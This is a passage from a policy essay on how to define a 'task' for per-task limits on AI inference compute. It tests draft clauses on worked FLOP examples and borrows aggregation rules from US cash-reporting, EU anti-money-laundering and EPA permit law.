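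The same approach would work for the email assistant. Its owner could estimate its compute use over a set period when switching it on, and the provider could later compare the estimate with the actual figure. The result would depend on the length of the period, because the assistant uses 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP over seven days, which is under the cap, but 1.8 × 10^18 over 30 days, which is over it. A projection is also less reliable here than in training, because a developer plans its own training, while the assistant's use depends on how much email other people send.

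A more basic difference is that every update in continuous training changes the same model, while an assistant's work on Monday's email usually contributes nothing to Tuesday's answers. It therefore makes sense to add up the training computation when estimating what the model can do. The assistant's yearly total measures how much someone uses it and is a poor guide to how much computation went into any one result.

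A limit on capability would work better if each piece of work under a standing order counted as a separate task. The parts-ordering agent, for example, may run for years, but each order begins when a part runs low and ends when the goods arrive. Anthropic recommends that always-on agents keep a list of incoming events and track the status of each one, which would give an auditor much of the necessary record. Events belonging to the same order would need a shared label, since one order can include a quote, an approval and a delivery.

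Runs should count as separate tasks only when their work is separate. Suppose someone tells an agent to wake up every hour, search a program for a weakness and save its notes for the next run. Each run uses one loop of 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP, so 30 days of runs use 1.57 × 10^19 FLOP. Each timer event is separate, just as each email is, but every run continues the search from the previous one, so all 720 runs should count as one task.

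## Testing a draft definition: what each boundary would capture

A drafter can test a definition on known jobs before anyone has to comply with it. The first test applies an illustrative limit of 10^17 FLOP per task to the example job. This limit is a tenth of the one in the earlier examples and is close to the compute a single attempt uses.

| Unit | Tokens counted | FLOP | Compared with the limit | Over the limit? |
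|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single call | 11,000 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2% | No |
| One agent loop | 109,000 | 2.18 × 10^16 | 22% | No |
| One attempt, with subagents | 545,000 | 1.09 × 10^17 | 109% | Yes |
| Three attempts | 1.6 million | 3.27 × 10^17 | 3.3 times | Yes |
| Ten-session project | 16.4 million | 3.27 × 10^18 | 33 times | Yes |
| Ten-session project, all context recounted | 450 million | 9 × 10^19 | 900 times | Yes |

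The last two rows cover the same work and differ only in whether cached text counts again at every call. Recounting it also raises the count for a single loop to 6 × 10^17 FLOP, so a limit written in total tokens would stop every loop in the example.

Near the limit, the formula for counting FLOP matters as much as the unit. One attempt exceeds the limit by only 9%. With three subagents instead of four, it would use 8.72 × 10^16 FLOP and comply. But if the legal formula included the compute used to attend to earlier text, the three-subagent version would count as about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP and exceed the limit.

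*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the smallest unit in the table. It proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget anyone can set for one call, with signed specifications and audit logs as proof. This is probably the easiest figure to verify, but the poster also notes that one agent's task can involve hundreds of calls. In the example, a declared budget of 1,000 tokens per call would be equally accurate whether the agent ran one loop or the whole project.

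The poster adds that aggregate inference can far exceed a model's training compute. That can be true across all customers, but not for a single task of this kind. On the example model, 300 calls with 100,000 reasoning tokens each would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/200,000 of the training compute.

### Five cases

Whether a definition catches the wrong jobs depends on the limit's purpose. The cases below assume that the limit is meant to address Ord's concern about very large amounts of computation being used for a few important results. They use the example model and leave out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text.

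| Case | Computation (FLOP) | Should the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: one agent translates 400 letters for a museum, using 2,000 tokens per letter | 4 × 10^14 per letter, 1.6 × 10^17 in all | No |
| Search: software runs one agent loop 1,000 times on the same problem and keeps the best result | 2.18 × 10^16 per run, 2.18 × 10^19 in all | Yes |
| Team: 20 agents run one loop each and produce a joint design | 2.18 × 10^16 per agent, 4.36 × 10^17 in all | Yes |
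| Assistant: an agent handles 100 emails a day for a year | 6 × 10^14 per email, 2.19 × 10^19 in all | No |
| Shared cache: two employees each ask one question about a 600,000-token manual | 1.2 × 10^17 for the manual, 2 × 10^14 per question | No |

The assistant and the search use almost exactly the same amount of computation in a year. No limit on the yearly total could stop one and allow the other, so the definition of the unit has to distinguish between them.

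A simple first draft might be based on the user turn:

> A task is all inference computation between a user's message and the system's final response.

This boundary captures the team and also the museum, which sent only one message. It misses the search, because the software can send the same request as 1,000 separate messages. It is unclear whether it captures the assistant, since an incoming email is arguably not a message from the user.

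The broader rule from the earlier sections counts everything under the root instruction:

> A task is all inference computation triggered directly or indirectly by one human instruction, including work by subagents and other models, and discarded attempts.

Now the limit catches the search. It also catches the assistant on its second day, at the 167th email, because every email falls under the same standing order. A second clause can divide work that has only the instruction in common:

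> Parts of that work are separate tasks if no part uses another's results and no person or program chooses among their results or combines them.

Each letter and each email then counts as a separate small task. The search still counts as one task because software chooses among the runs, and the team's work does too because the agents combine it.

The shared manual needs a third clause, because the first employee to ask a question could still exceed the limit.

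> Computation spent reading a document for several users belongs to the organisation's own account, not to any user's task.

| Case | User-turn draft | Root instruction | With the clause on separate parts | With the clause on shared documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Passes | Passes |
| Search | Wrongly missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Team | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
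| Assistant | Unclear | Wrongly caught | Passes | Passes |
| Shared cache | First user wrongly caught | First user wrongly caught | First user wrongly caught | Passes |

The clauses still need a rule for when a task ends, such as one based on the user's goal.

### How a few words move a case

A perfect score on five cases mostly shows that the clauses fit those cases. The definition still handles some slightly different requests badly. If the museum asks the agent to spell people's names consistently, work on later letters uses the results of earlier ones, and the whole job becomes one task of 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The same happens if a curator picks the ten best letters for an exhibition, because a person is choosing among the results.

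Security work is harder to classify. Suppose someone has an agent examine 1,000 programs for flaws, with one loop for each. An attacker who needs one flaw will choose among the results, so the loops form a single task of 2.18 × 10^19 FLOP. For a maintainer who wants all 1,000 reports and fixes every flaw they identify, the same loops are 1,000 small tasks. The model calls could be identical, and the provider can't see what anyone does with the reports, so it must either count the loops separately and miss the attacker or count them together and stop the maintainer.

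Small changes of wording have equally large effects:

| Change | Case | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uses another's results" becomes "could use another's results" | Assistant with a memory file | Each email is a task of 6 × 10^14 FLOP | One task, over the limit at the 167th email |
| "No person or program" becomes "no program" | Search in which a person picks the winner | One task of 2.18 × 10^19 FLOP | 1,000 tasks of 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP |
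| "Reading a document" becomes "processing a document" | 20 agents analyse a shared problem file overnight | 4.36 × 10^17 FLOP counts | Arguably none of it counts |
| "Inference computation" becomes "computation for all tokens in context" | One example loop | 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP, under the limit | 6 × 10^17 FLOP, over the limit |

The third change is the easiest to make by accident. Engineers often say a model "processes" text when they mean it reads the text, but the word could also cover hours of reasoning about it.

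### How other laws combine separate events

Financial regulators have long had to decide when to count several small transactions as one large one. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either cash in or cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids people to structure transactions to evade the reports.

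The bank needs only the person, the day and the amount, and doesn't have to decide whether two deposits serve the same purpose. But it does have to know about both deposits, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, deals with a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so it must file a currency transaction report whether the money goes to one recipient or two.

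The same applies when a job is split between AI providers. If provider A runs three of the five agents in the example and provider B runs two, A counts 6.54 × 10^16 FLOP and B counts 4.36 × 10^16, so neither reaches 10^17. Only the customer that ordered the repair knows that the attempt used 1.09 × 10^17, so a rule based on knowledge would require the customer to report.

Knowledge also needs a definition. Under the casino version of the cash rule, § 1021.313 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a casino counts as knowing whatever its employees learn at work, including from its books and logs. An AI provider under such a rule might avoid knowledge by having nobody examine the logs. American law applies a stricter standard, "has reason to know", to other businesses that receive large cash payments.

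The rule for those businesses, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), comes closest to a definition of a task. It defines a transaction as the underlying event that leads the customer to pay. If a lawyer's client pays $8,000 one month and $4,000 the next for the same criminal case, that is one transaction of $12,000. Separate transactions between the same two parties are related if they happen within 24 hours, or if the business knows or has reason to know that they belong to a connected series. A coin dealer who sells the same person $9,000 of gold coins on three successive days must therefore add the sales together if the dealer knows or has reason to know that they are connected.

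Applied to inference, this rule would combine everything a customer does within 24 hours. It would also combine the parts of a longer job if the provider had reason to know that they were connected. The search would still be counted as a whole if it ran for a month and the provider's logs showed the same problem every day. The museum would exceed the limit if it finished its letters in one day. The cash rule also combines purchases that may be unrelated. In one of its examples, a person buys two items at a one-day auction for $9,240 and $1,732.50, and the auction house must report the total of $10,972.50.

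In another example, someone bets $3,000 in cash at each of five windows at a racetrack that has 100. The track doesn't have to report the $15,000 total if no window or central office would normally have reason to know about the bets at the other windows. A provider that never links its customers' calls could claim the same exemption, so a law on inference would need to require linking as well as reporting.

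### Dependence instead of timing

The EU is taking a less mechanical approach. Its anti-money-laundering regulation requires firms to check a customer's identity for occasional transactions of €10,000 or more, and linked transactions count together toward that threshold. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted criteria for linking them. In February, its *Article 3 Criteria for identifying linked transactions* (2026) listed payments for the same purchase, customers acting in concert, use of the same digital infrastructure, and transactions that can be completed only after an earlier one. Money-transfer firms and some others would have to consider a rolling one-month period.

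The criterion about an earlier transaction resembles the clause on whether one part of the work uses another's results. However, it applies only when the same firm handles all the transactions, so it would not cover the job split between two AI providers.

Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence that requests belong to the same task. GDF (2026), a trade body for digital-asset firms, argued that a shared internet address or device should not link transactions without another sign of a common origin, destination or purpose. The same objection applies to employees who share a cache. OpenAI and Anthropic keep each organisation's cache separate, so a shared cache shows that two people belong to the same organisation, but not that they are working on the same task.

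AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), the consultation paper behind the list, explains that meeting a criterion doesn't automatically link two transactions, and that transactions may be linked without meeting any of them. Firms need to use only information they have or should have. In its *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), the European Banking Federation complained of legal and operational uncertainty and asked for criteria that work as risk indicators, not automatic triggers. AMLA finalised the standard on 1 October 2026 and sent it to the European Commission for adoption.

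American air-pollution law requires a large plant to get a major permit before a change that would raise its emissions by more than a set amount, so an owner could try to avoid the permit by dividing one expansion into several small ones. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), the owner must combine changes that are "substantially related", meaning that they have a substantial technical or economic connection. Happening at the same time isn't enough to make changes related. The agency presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, but evidence of a plan to build in phases can overcome that presumption.

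An EPA (2018) fact sheet explains that the agency also rejects grouping changes just because they support the plant's overall basic purpose. An earlier memorandum about a 3M research site had suggested this approach, and the agency worried that readers could take it to mean that almost all activities at a plant were related. A limit on AI projects would have the same problem if it treated "maintaining the company's software" as one task.

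The economic test could improve the clause on separate parts. In the search, no run uses another's results, but a single run has such a tiny chance of success that it would hardly be worth ordering without the rest of the 1,000. Each museum letter, however, is worth translating on its own, even if a curator later picks ten for an exhibition. A drafter could therefore replace "chooses among their results" with a test of whether the customer would have ordered each part without the others.

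That question takes judgment, and the agency's experience suggests that a mechanical rule is unlikely to answer it. In 2006 the agency proposed writing its principles into the regulations, but it found a bright line too difficult to draw and settled for an interpretation that officials apply case by case. Its three-year presumption reflects how long companies take to plan and fund construction, so the equivalent for AI agents would have to be much shorter.

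### A report or a hard stop

The American cash rules require a business to report large cash payments but not to refuse them. The business keeps a running total of related payments for up to a year, and has 15 days to file a report after the payment that takes the total over $10,000.

A limit on inference that only triggers a report could work in much the same way. The provider would add up the computation afterwards, and an auditor would have time to check whether the parts of a job were separate. Rough figures would be good enough. If the count for one attempt at the example repair were off by up to 20%, it could fall anywhere between 8.7 × 10^16 and 1.31 × 10^17 FLOP. The provider might then miss a required report, but it could reduce that risk by reporting everything above 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

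The auditor would still need records that the provider had not deleted. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but retains no data for some customers by arrangement. Google's retention periods are 60 and 90 days for different models. An audit that relied on the content of messages would have to begin within weeks, or the law would have to make providers keep private conversations for longer. Token counts and identifiers are much less sensitive, and a provider could keep them after deleting the text.

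A hard stop requires counting computation while the agents work. Under a limit of 10^17 FLOP, the example attempt would stop with about 92% of the work done. The company would have used nearly all the computation but might not have a repair.

Delays in the count also matter more for a stop. If the search runs all 1,000 loops in parallel over an hour, it passes the limit after about 17 seconds. A provider whose totals were five minutes out of date would not discover the breach until the search had used about 19 times its allowance.

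The provider can't apply the clause on separate parts in real time either. The museum's agent reaches 10^17 FLOP when it finishes the 250th letter, and nobody knows then whether someone will later combine the translations. The provider has to stop the agent or let it continue on the assumption that the letters are separate. It would have to make the same choice about the search.

One way to avoid this is to set two thresholds. A report could be due at 10^17 FLOP under the full definition, while an automatic stop applies at 10^19 FLOP to everything under one root instruction, whether or not its parts are separate. The stop would not affect the museum, the team or the whole example project, but it would end the search after about 459 runs. The email assistant would reach it after 167 days, so standing orders would need a periodic reset. The drawback of a count simple enough to enforce in real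 time is that anyone running a search of fewer than 459 runs would only have to file a report.

### Limits that avoid the word "task"

Other units would avoid most of these problems. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting inference speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. A rolling total would count all of a customer's computation over a fixed period. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that AI companies account for all their computation by type of work, with no limit on individual jobs. The table compares the three, with the rolling total limited to 10^17 FLOP per customer per day.

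| Unit | The example project | Which of the five cases it would catch | What the counter has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of inference | 0.03 seconds at the limit | None | The speed of the computers |
| Rolling daily total | 3.27 × 10^17 FLOP each working day, over the limit | Documents, search, team and shared cache, if done in one day | Who the customer is |
| Company-wide accounting | About three chip-hours of customer service | None | What the company's work is for |

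**Speed of inference.** Aguirre's limit is the easiest to check without reading what users write, because it depends on the hardware. Under the sample plan, chips in any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the limit, would need permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The limit is meant to prevent anyone from running an extremely powerful system, and restricting speed is a sensible way to do that.

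A cluster limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is far too high to control a single job, even the search with all its runs in the same hour. A cluster also serves many users at once. On the example model, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for half a million 1,000-token answers every second, so the first service to reach the limit might be a very popular chatbot that does nothing unusual for any one user. If the limit were gradually lowered to catch the search, it would shut down ordinary services long before it was low enough.

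The drafter also has to define "cluster". Aguirre's table of risk tiers applies the limit to any model that exceeds the rate, while the definition refers to the cluster performing the inference. If a provider runs one model at ten sites, each at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, it exceeds the limit when the rate is measured per model but not when it is measured per cluster.

**Rolling totals.** A total per customer is the closest equivalent to the American cash rule, and providers already have most of what it requires. Ansari lists account identity and usage limits among the mechanisms that are ready now. When Ansari collected the figures in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and its top standard tier allowed up to 10 million. The example project has about 8.9 million input tokens, excluding cached text. A customer would need about five hours to submit them on the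 lowest tier and less than a minute on the top tier.

Those limits show that providers can cap each customer's use while a job is running. A legal limit on a customer's total use would be more intrusive, because the provider would have to confirm who stands behind each account. Ansari notes that today's account checks fall short of the full identity checks banks perform. But enforcing the limit would not require anyone to read the customer's messages or work out which calls belong together.

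A limit on the daily total treats one large job the same as many small ones. If a company's 1,000 employees each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question, they use 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 20 times the daily limit. Raising the limit for large companies would fix that, but would also let them run the best-of-1,000 search that a small company couldn't. The assistant uses 6 × 10^16 FLOP a day, so it stays under the limit. The search would too if its owner spread it over 218 days.

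**Company-wide accounting.** Dean and Larsen's proposal is part of a plan to slow AI development. Each company would log all its computation in chip-hours and divide it into research, inference for customers, internal inference and monitoring. It would then sort the entries by whether they help make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the shares before the company published them, for example every two weeks. In their illustration, 64% of a company's computation goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

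The accounts would suit a limit on a company's priorities. Larsen and Dean, in a post with the same title a day later, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

All five test cases would count as serving customers, which the plan encourages. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a related proposal, goes further and suggests that companies should devote at least, say, 70% of their computation to outside customers. A customer's huge search would count toward that minimum.

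The accounts are also too coarse to reveal a single job. On chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 30% of that speed, the search would take about 20 chip-hours. A company with a million such chips has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. For this company, 6% of the two-week total would be enough to run about a million such searches.

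The proposed underlying log is more useful for a per-task limit than the published shares are. It would record the model, the number of tokens and the customer's account for each piece of customer inference. For research jobs, it would also record which agent started the work and which further agents that agent started. It would not record these links for customers' jobs, so a regulator would have to add them to identify the search.

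Privacy depends on who sees the log. The public would get only the shares, the method and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects. The database would hold transcripts of customers' conversations, unless a customer has an agreement that the company won't retain them. Sorting work by purpose would sometimes require those transcripts, while a limit based on tokens wouldn't. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that "capabilities" has no crisp definition and many edge cases. Their proposal avoids defining a task, but an auditor would still have to decide what a piece of work was for.
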